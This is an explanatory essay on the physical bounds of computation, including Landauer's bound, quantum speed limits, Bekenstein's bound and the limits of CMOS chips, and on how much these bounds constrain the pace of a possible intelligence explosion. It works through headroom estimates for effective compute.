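# Physical limits on computation and the pace of an intelligence explosion

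## Two claims about limits

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence to far above human level, caused by machines improving machines. Writers disagree about whether the rise must also accelerate, or continue without end, to count as one. Physical limits on computation are the bounds that physics sets on how much computing a given amount of matter, energy, space and time can do. One is the speed of light, because no signal inside a computer can travel faster than it. Another is Landauer's bound, the minimum heat that must be released when one bit of information is erased.

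A common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion combines two claims. The first is that computers are physical, so their intelligence cannot grow forever, which is very probably right. The second is that talk of an explosion is therefore overblown, but this needs a separate argument about how fast intelligence can grow rather than how far.

The question now has some practical importance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists cases in which AI has already done part of the work of AI research, such as finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices and writing code for new AI systems. Leading companies increasingly talk of having each system do more of the work of building its successor.

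### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chalmers 2010, *The Singularity*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He thought the first one would be the last invention anyone needed to make, and expected it by 2000.

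Chalmers, a philosopher, explains why the process would repeat. If people build a machine more intelligent than any person, it will be better than they are at designing machines. Since they were able to build a machine as intelligent as this one, it should be able to build one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows.

All of this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis might be false. In one of his examples, a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it, but there is no intelligence explosion, because even an endless series of these gains compounds to only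 about 21 percent over the original system.

A second gap in Good's argument is that it gives the order in which the machines appear but not how long each generation takes, which might be a week or a century.

### The halving series

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, supplied the clock. In its best-known form the model goes like this. Suppose that engineers working at human speed need two years to double the speed of computers. Now give the job to AI researchers that run on those same computers. They too need two years of work for the first doubling. But after it they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work fit into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes half a year, the next a quarter, and the total is

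2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

To see why the sum is finite, call it S. Everything after the first term is the same series at half the size, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. When each doubling ends, the time left until the end of year four equals the time that doubling took, and the next doubling takes only half of that. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within four years. This is a literal singularity, meaning growth in which a quantity passes every finite level before some finite date.

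Most of the speedup comes very late. The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours. The twentieth takes two minutes, and by then the computers run a million times faster than at the start.

Both Chalmers and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quote the series from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published it in 1996. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halves every four years with only the existing human computer scientists at work. Adding an equal number of AIs that do the same research would cut the halving time to two years. Cheaper computing then buys more of these AIs for the same money, and they make computing cheaper still.

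The speed of this loop depends on the budget. If a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending, they take 11.11 years.

From the beginning, forecasters could reject endless growth and still predict enormous growth, as Solomonoff did. He did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere near that point. He still expected growth by a factor of at least 100 over those 11 years, which would leave the world with the equivalent of a scientific community a hundred times its former size.

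### Two claims, and a road to the sea

Physics does seem to rule out an endless intelligence explosion. Chalmers grants that the doublings cannot go on forever if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even if the universe is classical and its energy finite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field thinks they would. People then make one of two claims, often without noticing which one they are making.

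1. The ceiling claim: physics sets a level that machine intelligence can never pass, however long it grows.
2. The slowdown claim: physical constraints will slow the growth of machine intelligence before it is far above human level.

"Far above" is vague, but it can be made more precise. Chalmers suggests a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, gives a more usable standard: a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

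Neither claim implies the other. A driver whose road ends at the sea, 600 kilometres away, cannot go any further than that, but can still get there in six hours on a clear motorway. A traffic jam ten kilometres from home would slow the driver just as much if the road continued across a continent. The fact that the road ends is therefore no evidence about the traffic.

The ceiling claim can support the slowdown claim, but only with the extra premise that headroom is small. Headroom is the factor by which a quantity can still grow before it reaches its ceiling. If it is small, growth will stop early, whatever its pace until then. People who move straight from "physics sets limits" to "so there will be no explosion" are assuming this premise. It may be true, but establishing it requires measuring the headroom as well as showing that a limit exists.

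Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits, so he expects that both speed and intelligence could go far beyond the human level. Hutter, a computer scientist, makes both claims. He thinks the laws of physics will likely prevent a strict singularity, but that present computers are so far from the limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would give a fair approximation to one. He adds that engineering difficulties may stop the process well before that point. This is a version of the slowdown claim, which could be true even if the physical limits are far away.

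The slowdown claim also has defenders. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews the critics' arguments, which include physical bottlenecks as well as doubts from sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad about whether growth would accelerate at all.

Ord distinguishes a ceiling on the level of intelligence from an upper limit on how fast it can rise, which I will call a pace limit. Growth can have a pace limit without having a ceiling.

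A cap on the yearly increase eventually makes growth linear, while a cap on the yearly percentage increase makes it exponential at a steady rate. Growth continues forever in both cases, and whether it looks slow depends entirely on how high the cap is.

### Four ways to grow

Both claims are about the shape of a curve, and most of the discussion involves four shapes. Let A be the quantity that is growing and dA/dt its growth per unit of time. The relative growth rate is dA/dt divided by A.

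Linear growth adds the same amount every year: dA/dt = k.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year: dA/dt = kA. The doubling time never changes.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level of A, as in dA/dt = kA². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, which is the halving series. Ord gives the general form, in which A reaches infinity at a finite date for any exponent above 1.

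Logistic growth follows the equation dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling on A. While A is a tiny fraction of K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A nears K, the term approaches 0 and A levels off.

Here is how the four compare if each starts at 1, with k at 0.1 per year and the logistic ceiling at 1,000.

| Growth | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
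|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 6 | 11 |
| Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | 100 | none | none |
| Logistic | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 129 | 957 |

The hyperbolic row has no entries after year 10 because the formula reaches infinity in that year. The exponential and logistic rows agree to two decimal places throughout the first decade, even though only logistic growth has a ceiling.

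In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. The population was then doubling about every 30 years. Under their formula, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025, and the population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026, as Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

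The formula held up until the 1990s, though it had to fail eventually. It failed when falling birth rates slowed population growth, at a point far below any physical limit. People who doubt an intelligence explosion can fairly cite this case as an example of growth slowing, but not of growth reaching a physical limit.

### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

The gaps are too large to express conveniently as percentages, so people measure them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of a hundred, and six are a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings.

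They often count effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A new training method that gets the same result from a third of the calculations helps a laboratory as much as tripling its stock of chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, about 2.5 for spending on hardware, and about 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. They call this estimate conservative, and warn that the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

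Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. How long the remaining headroom lasts also depends on which factors keep growing. Six orders of magnitude would last six years at the combined rate, but about 34 years if better hardware were the only source of growth.

How much physical limits matter to an intelligence explosion depends on the answers to three questions. How many orders of magnitude above present machines are the limits? What slows growth before it reaches them, and how soon? If machine intelligence rises rapidly and then levels off far above the human level, does that count as an explosion?

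## The physical bounds on computation

Estimating how much computers can still improve starts with the physical limits on how little heat they can give off, how many operations they can do per second and how much information they can hold. The limit on heat is the best known, and it is also the one that a different design of computer could largely avoid.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, Landauer (1961) pictured a bit as a particle that can rest in either of two valleys with a hill between them. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. To set the bit to 1, someone who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the hill, slow it on the way down and get back all the energy used. If they know that it is already on the right, they can leave it alone.

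A computer resets a bit without checking its value, applying the same push in either case. Landauer showed that no such push can work without friction, which produces heat. Without friction, the laws of mechanics also work in reverse. If a frictionless push could take both starting positions to the right-hand valley, reversing it would take one starting position to two different places, which mechanics does not allow.

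How much heat follows from entropy, which for a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A bit that may be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. After the reset it has none. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T that means taking in heat of at least

Q = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is (1.38 × 10^-23) × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

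Erasing is an example of what Landauer called a logically irreversible operation, one whose output does not determine its input. Another is AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Ordinary computers perform such operations constantly, so the bound applies to them.

Landauer's limit, kT ln 2 of energy per erased bit, is lower for a colder computer, but a refrigerator that pumps the heat back out to room temperature uses at least as much energy as the cold saves. The limit also assumes that 0 and 1 take up equal room in the memory. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with two unequal energy valleys, in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 of work on average. The principle has had persistent critics, notably the philosophers John Earman and John Norton, whose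 papers appear in the reading list *Landauer's Principle*.

### Testing it with a bead in water

In 2012 a group in Lyon used a laser to create Landauer's two valleys. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) calls this the first verification of Landauer's principle with a generic one-bit memory. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto give the full account in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). The bit was a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. The laser beam jumped between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, which was fast enough to act on the bead as two steady traps.

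They began each erasure with a strong beam. The barrier between the traps was then more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop across by chance. They dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, and moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead towards the left-hand trap, wherever it had started. Then they stopped the flow and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting and calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path.

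The average heat fell as the push got slower. With τ for the length of the push in seconds, the results fit

Q = kT (ln 2 + 8.15/τ),

which gives about 2.3 kT for a five-second push and 1.1 kT for a twenty-second one. This version of the fit takes Landauer's ln 2 for granted. When the experimenters let the data choose the limit for very slow pushes, it came out at 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT. That is a good match, since each point had an error of about 0.15 kT.

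The bound holds only for the average heat over many runs. Some single runs gave off less, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules can carry the bead across without outside work.

A weakness of the experiment is that the erasure sometimes failed. The analysis counted only the runs in which the bead reached the correct trap, and even the slowest push, at 40 seconds, succeeded only about 80 percent of the time. An unreliable erasure can release less heat. The minimum in that case is about 0.19 kT, and the average over all the runs was 0.26 kT, still above the limit. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) classes the first test as partial erasure and reports a version in which a feedback system steers the particle to create a virtual pair of valleys. According to Bérut and colleagues, a better-controlled experiment of this kind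 later confirmed that the extra heat falls as 1/τ.

Faster erasure takes more energy because of friction. The drag on the bead is proportional to its speed through the water, so moving it a distance d in time τ takes a force proportional to d/τ. Work is force times distance, so the wasted energy is proportional to d²/τ, and halving the time doubles it. Only an infinitely slow erasure would dissipate exactly kT ln 2. By the fitted formula, this bead would need about two minutes to come within 10 percent of that limit.

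The figure of two minutes per bit, which would be far too slow for a practical computer, is for a large bead in water. A smaller bit with less friction can be much faster. Physicists are still working out the trade-off between work and duration for memories with little friction, which *Work as a function of protocol duration* (2026) examines.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered whether a computer could avoid erasing information by keeping a record of everything it would otherwise throw away. He rejected the idea because the record would soon clutter the memory, and clearing it for the next job would mean erasing it. He concluded that irreversible steps are essential to useful computing.

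Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the record without erasing it:

1. Run the program forwards and record every step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory, which is a reversible operation.
3. Run the program backwards. Each backward step uses up its own entry in the record, until the record is blank again and the machine holds its original input.

Only the input and the answer remain. The method works because the record is not random data, and the machine that produced it can also undo it one entry at a time.

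Bennett estimated that the reversible version of a program needs about twice as many steps as the original, plus enough temporary storage for the record. For long jobs the storage is the bigger problem. A program that takes a trillion steps on a million cells of memory would need a record with a trillion entries. Bennett proposed splitting the job into segments and undoing the record of each segment before starting the next. This cuts the temporary storage for n steps on s cells to about 2√(ns), or two billion in this example, but the machine must do every original step four times, twice forwards and twice backwards.

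By 1991 Landauer had come to accept that computers have no unavoidable energy consumption per step, and he told physicists so in *Information Is Physical*. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews some direct evidence for this, an experiment in which moving electric charge through a resistor without erasing any information dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

By the same rule as for the bead, each operation still makes less heat when it is done more slowly. A slower machine also does fewer operations per second, so its power use falls for both reasons. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, explained to FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the power to a quarter, so two chips at half speed do the work of one at full speed for half the electricity. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this suits AI particularly well because AI programs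 already spread their work over many processors, and cooler chips can sit closer together.

Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.41 for the chip's adder circuit and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is a conventional circuit's energy use divided by the new circuit's, 1.41 means a saving of 29 percent, which is consistent with the Science News figure.

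Earley said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised because most of its effort went into the resonator, which recycles the energy. In April 2026 Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's silicon as proof of concept. Vaire expects all computing to be reversible in 15 years, which looks optimistic for a technology at this stage. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that present chips use millions of times the minimum energy set by Landauer's bound, so a saving of 30 percent barely narrows the gap. Reversible chips can recover energy, but they are still nowhere near beating the bound in a working processor.

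### Energy limits speed

A perfect reversible computer would give off no heat, but it would still need energy, much as a frictionless pendulum has energy without using any up. The amount of energy limits how fast the computer can run.

In quantum mechanics, two states of a system are fully distinguishable if they are orthogonal, which means that their overlap is zero. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 has to get from one such state to another. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a time of at least

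t = h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

The proof is short. Any quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies, and each part rotates like a clock hand, faster if its energy is higher. If part n has weight p_n and energy E_n, the overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ), with ħ = h/2π.

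Margolus and Levitin apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which is true for every x from zero upwards, to each part and add up the results:

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When the overlap S reaches zero, Re S and Im S are both zero. The inequality then reduces to 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/(4E). The clock hands of a low-energy state turn slowly, so they cannot cancel one another out early.

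A system can therefore flip back and forth between two states at most 4E/h times per second. For a long sequence of different states, the limit is half that, 2E/h, or about 3 × 10^33 changes per second for each joule. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change the total, because each processor gets less energy and runs proportionately slower.

Some real systems can reach the limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that does, and shows that a noisy state that gives some probability to every possible state of the system can never reach it.

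An older and cruder version of this bound is called Bremermann's limit. In 1962 Hans Bremermann conjectured that no machine, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. He took all the energy in the mass, mc², and assumed from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that handling one bit in time t requires an energy of at least h/t. This gives mc²/h bits per second, or 1.4 × 10^47 for one gram, which he rounded up. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, which does not set a minimum time for measuring an energy. His number was still about right, since Margolus and Levitin's rate for flipping between two states, with E = mc², is exactly four times mc²/h.

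The bound is stated per second because it limits how fast a machine can run. It doesn't establish when anyone will build a machine that fast.

### How much information fits

Jacob Bekenstein's bound concerns memory, and it came out of a puzzle about black holes. When a package of information falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from the outside world, which seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. The law survives if the black hole has an entropy of its own, proportional to the area of its surface. Swallowing the package enlarges that surface, by an amount that depends on the package's energy E and radius R. If the package held more entropy than this growth makes up for, total entropy would fall. In bits, the most it can hold is

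I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2),

where c is the speed of light.

For one kilogram of matter in a sphere with a volume of one litre, this works out at about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, states the bound for complete systems whose own gravity is weak, with E including all of their energy. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) explains that many counterexamples count the energy of fields inside a box but ignore the energy of the box itself. Counterexamples that are harder to dismiss involve a very large number of otherwise identical types of particle, since the type present could then encode information. Bekenstein examined several such cases and argued that each obeys the bound. *The Bekenstein Bound* still concludes that whether the bound holds depends on how one defines the system, its radius, its energy and its entropy.

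### A one-kilogram computer

The physicist Seth Lloyd considered these limits together in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), asking what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if it were limited only by the laws of physics.

A computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second, where h is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc² = 8.99 × 10^16 joules, so its limit is 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

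Lloyd calculated the memory limit as the greatest entropy that the kilogram's energy can have in a litre, assuming for simplicity that it all takes the form of light. This gives a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and a memory of 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold. He did not use Bekenstein's bound because it is far too high for matter at this density, though it becomes exact for a black hole. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would leave its speed unchanged but reduce its memory to 3.8 × 10^16 bits.

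In the one-litre version, each bit can flip more than 10^19 times per second. Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine, during which every bit flips roughly ten billion times. The parts would therefore have to work almost independently, because a signal from one side would reach the other only after billions of steps.

Errors are the worst problem. The computer can run reversibly, but it has to erase its errors, and erasing each wrong bit uses kT ln 2 of energy, where T is now the temperature of the surroundings. Lloyd calculated that the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would consume 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun, and would use the energy equivalent of its entire mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd took this as a clear sign that a real machine would have to run below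 the maximum speed.

He did not expect anyone to build one. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and he did not guarantee that engineers would ever reach the limits. He also worked out a less extreme version made of ordinary matter, a kilogram of which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and flipped it 10^15 times per second, which normal electrical forces between nuclei and electrons would allow, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second. That is ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate figure and probably the more sensible ceiling, though nobody knows how to build that machine either.

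Small quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as the energy in each flip permits, according to Lloyd. They are slow because almost all of their energy remains in the form of mass.

### An accelerating universe

A bigger computer could do more than Lloyd's, but the supply of matter is also limited. The expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, a civilisation can never reach anything beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, or receive new signals from it, because the distance grows too fast for light to cross.

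Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much computing this leaves for the whole future. They imagined a shell of self-copying machines that spreads out at nearly the speed of light, turns matter into radiation and beams the energy home. Signals from machines that go more than halfway to the horizon can never get back, and the expansion of space weakens the beams from machines that stop before that point. About one sixty-fourth of the energy inside the horizon, or roughly 3.5 × 10^67 joules, arrives.

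The horizon gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and no computer can stay colder than that without using energy. Krauss and Starkman take kT ln 2 at this temperature as the energy needed to process each bit. Dividing the available energy by this amount gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for all future computing.

The assumption that every step uses up energy is open to doubt, since Bennett's reversible method does not need to do so. Krauss and Starkman had addressed this objection in an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, where they argued that a conscious being has to observe things and, with a finite memory, has to forget things, and that both give off heat. Their later paper also has a second calculation that does not depend on the assumption. In it, the machines compute where they are, at the Margolus-Levitin rate, until they lose contact with home. The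 total is about a sixth of the first figure. Neither limit would apply to a central computer that ran reversibly for ever, if such a thing could exist.

Krauss and Starkman conclude from the limit of 10^120 that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot continue for more than 600 years. Their paper does not show the calculation, but the figure can be reproduced by starting from a single bit. Reaching 1.35 × 10^120 takes about 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months each. With two years per doubling, which they also mention, it would take about 800 years. If computing power grew tenfold every year, it would take 120 years.

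Lloyd did a similar calculation for his one-kilogram machine and got 250 years, although he thought the doubling was highly unlikely to last that long. He called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". The laws of nature determine the figures of 10^50 operations per second and 10^120 bits, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but every date in these calculations depends on an assumed growth rate.

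## How far present machines are from the bounds

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and does the equivalent of roughly 10^15 operations per second. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would do 25 orders of magnitude more. Nobody knows how to close that gap, so people estimating how much AI can still improve use limits closer to real engineering.

The most complete estimate comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues, cited earlier for comparing chips with Landauer's bound, asked how far effective compute could grow if regulation and other human constraints did not limit it. They call the result a rough research note, and its arithmetic is easy to follow.

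### Adding up the headroom

They divide the possible growth between better software, better chips and more chips.

For software, they compared machine learning with human learning. They estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29. If one operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 needs 100,000 times as many to learn, so software can improve by at least five orders of magnitude. They added another 4 to 10 orders because the brain is not the best possible learner, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

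The estimate for chips starts from Landauer's bound, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. AI programs mostly multiply and add numbers, and each such step is called a floating-point operation. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one erases eight bits. The estimate adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to ten erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. It puts present chips at about 10^13 operations per joule. The gap is a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, reported as about 6.

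One estimate of how far the number of chips could grow uses energy as the limit. Data centres consume 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3 percent. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by about 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's light in space would multiply it by another billion.

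Effective compute is a product, so the orders of magnitude add:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's bound | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, on Earth's solar energy | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, on all the Sun's energy | 9 | 32 |

The companion report *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives 13 orders of magnitude for software in its summary and 12 in its main text. Using 13 makes the last two totals 24 and 33. The difference matters little because the software figure alone is uncertain by six orders of magnitude.

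The companion report also converts these numbers into jumps in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such jump has recently taken about three orders of magnitude of effective compute. If that continued, software improvements alone would allow four more jumps, and all the improvements possible on Earth would allow seven or eight.

The rows differ greatly in quality. Anyone can check the last two. Humanity used energy at a rate of about 16 trillion watts in 2021, and 3,000 times that is more than a quarter of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, so the five orders on Earth would require covering a large part of the planet with solar panels. The Sun's total output is about eight billion times that larger figure, so nine orders is slightly too low. The chip row depends on a well-tested physical bound and a debatable count of erasures, while the software row, the largest of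 the four, is not based on any physical law.

### The inputs in 2026

The figure of 10^13 operations per joule was too high for the chips of 2025, and still is for many chips now in use. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers. By Nvidia's specifications, a GPU in the newer Grace Blackwell systems performs 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second on about 1,200 watts, or 2.1 × 10^12 per joule. It performs twice as many with 8-bit numbers, the precision Davidson and colleagues chose for their limit. Their figure is closer to what the chip achieves with 4-bit numbers. Using the 8-bit figure instead raises the headroom slightly, from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 6.9.

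The assumption of ten erasures per operation is a more serious problem, and correcting it lowers the limit. Ten is about the minimum for the operation as a whole, but an ordinary circuit builds a multiplication out of hundreds of logic gates and discards information at each one. If an 8-bit multiplication switches about 120 transistors, a low estimate for a conventional design, and every switch counts as an erasure, the limit falls by a factor of 12. Only a circuit that is already mostly reversible internally could get down to ten erasures.

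The guess about GPT-6 now looks the least accurate. Davidson and colleagues assumed that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 would match the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Each new GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue that trend. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, largely because improving a model after its main training had become the quicker way to make progress, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*.

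*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. If 100,000 of them ran for three months at 40 percent of their top speed, a typical rate for a large training run, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations, less than a hundredth of the guess. A longer run, more chips or lower precision could raise the figure several times over, but not a hundredfold.

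No data centre could have completed 10^29 operations in time. In December 2025 the largest one could complete just over 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so 10^29 is equivalent to 5,000 such runs, which would have taken that data centre about 20 years. Epoch AI expects the largest sites of 2030 to support runs of between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 operations (*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*). The guess was therefore reasonable for the end of the decade, but wrong about which model would reach 10^29.

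Using 10^27 in the calculation cuts the gap between machine and human learning from five orders of magnitude to three, and the software total from 12 to 10, but it doesn't lower the ceiling itself. If GPT-6 Astra is as able as the system Davidson and colleagues had in mind, its developers have already found two of the orders of magnitude that the estimate counted as still to come. If it is less able, a system that matches top human experts may need more training than Astra did, which would restore part of the gap. Huang's announcement that artificial general intelligence had arrived doesn't settle which is true, since his company sold OpenAI the chips.

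### Where silicon stops

Today's chips all use one kind of silicon circuit, called CMOS, which will stop improving long before it reaches Landauer's bound. Davidson and colleagues allow for 6 orders of magnitude of improvement in total, with about 2 of them coming from CMOS.

The figure comes from *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (2023), by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI. They estimated the energy the best possible CMOS chip would use for its two main tasks, switching transistors and charging wires.

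A transistor needs an energy barrier high enough to keep random heat from flipping its bit. The bead in the Lyon experiment hopped over a barrier of 8 kT about once every 3,000 seconds. If each of the 80 billion transistors in an H100 held a bit that flipped this often, the chip would make 27 million errors per second. Ho and colleagues therefore put the minimum energy for one switch at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, or about 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound. CMOS chips lose most of this energy as heat at each switch because they discharge their transistors abruptly.

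Ho and colleagues estimated that each operation takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. The lowest plausible number is 30 because a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. Real chips also have many transistors that do other work. Multiplying the H100's transistor count by its clock speed and dividing by the operations it performs per second gives 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation, while a multiplier of that size needs only about 4,800. Ho and colleagues think that at least a third of the chip serves this kind of work, which still leaves about ten times as many transistors as the arithmetic requires.

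Shrinking a chip's components does not solve the problem of energy use in its wires. Charging a wire takes energy proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage, and a centimetre of wire needs about as much charge on a new chip as on an old one. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, sending a single bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule), while a whole 16-bit operation takes about 150. Spreading the wires further apart would help, but light travels only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle, so a fast chip has to stay compact.

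Ho and colleagues ran a simulation over all these ranges and got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is sixteen times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14. That is about 200 times as efficient as an H100. They give a range of 50 to 1,000 times, with an even chance that progress reaches 200. Grace Blackwell is already 1.5 times as efficient as an H100, which leaves a factor of about 140.

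The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, CMOS would reach its ceiling in about 19 years, while Landauer's bound would be more than 60 years away. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2023) warns that conventional CMOS logic is "fast approaching practical limits" and presents reversible versions of the same circuits as a way past them.

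The limits of a particular technology can be far below the limits of physics, though people often confuse the two. ENIAC, completed in 1946, ran on vacuum tubes. Ho and colleagues note that modern processors do roughly a quadrillion times more computing per joule. Vacuum tubes could never have delivered that improvement, which engineers achieved by switching to transistors and then putting the transistors on chips. Even an accurate estimate of the best possible vacuum-tube computer would therefore have greatly underestimated what later computers could do.

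A replacement for CMOS may not arrive before CMOS reaches its limits. Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because building them would require a thorough redesign, and the early prototypes described above recover only a modest share of their energy. For the next ten or twenty years, the limits of CMOS may well constrain how far machines can improve.

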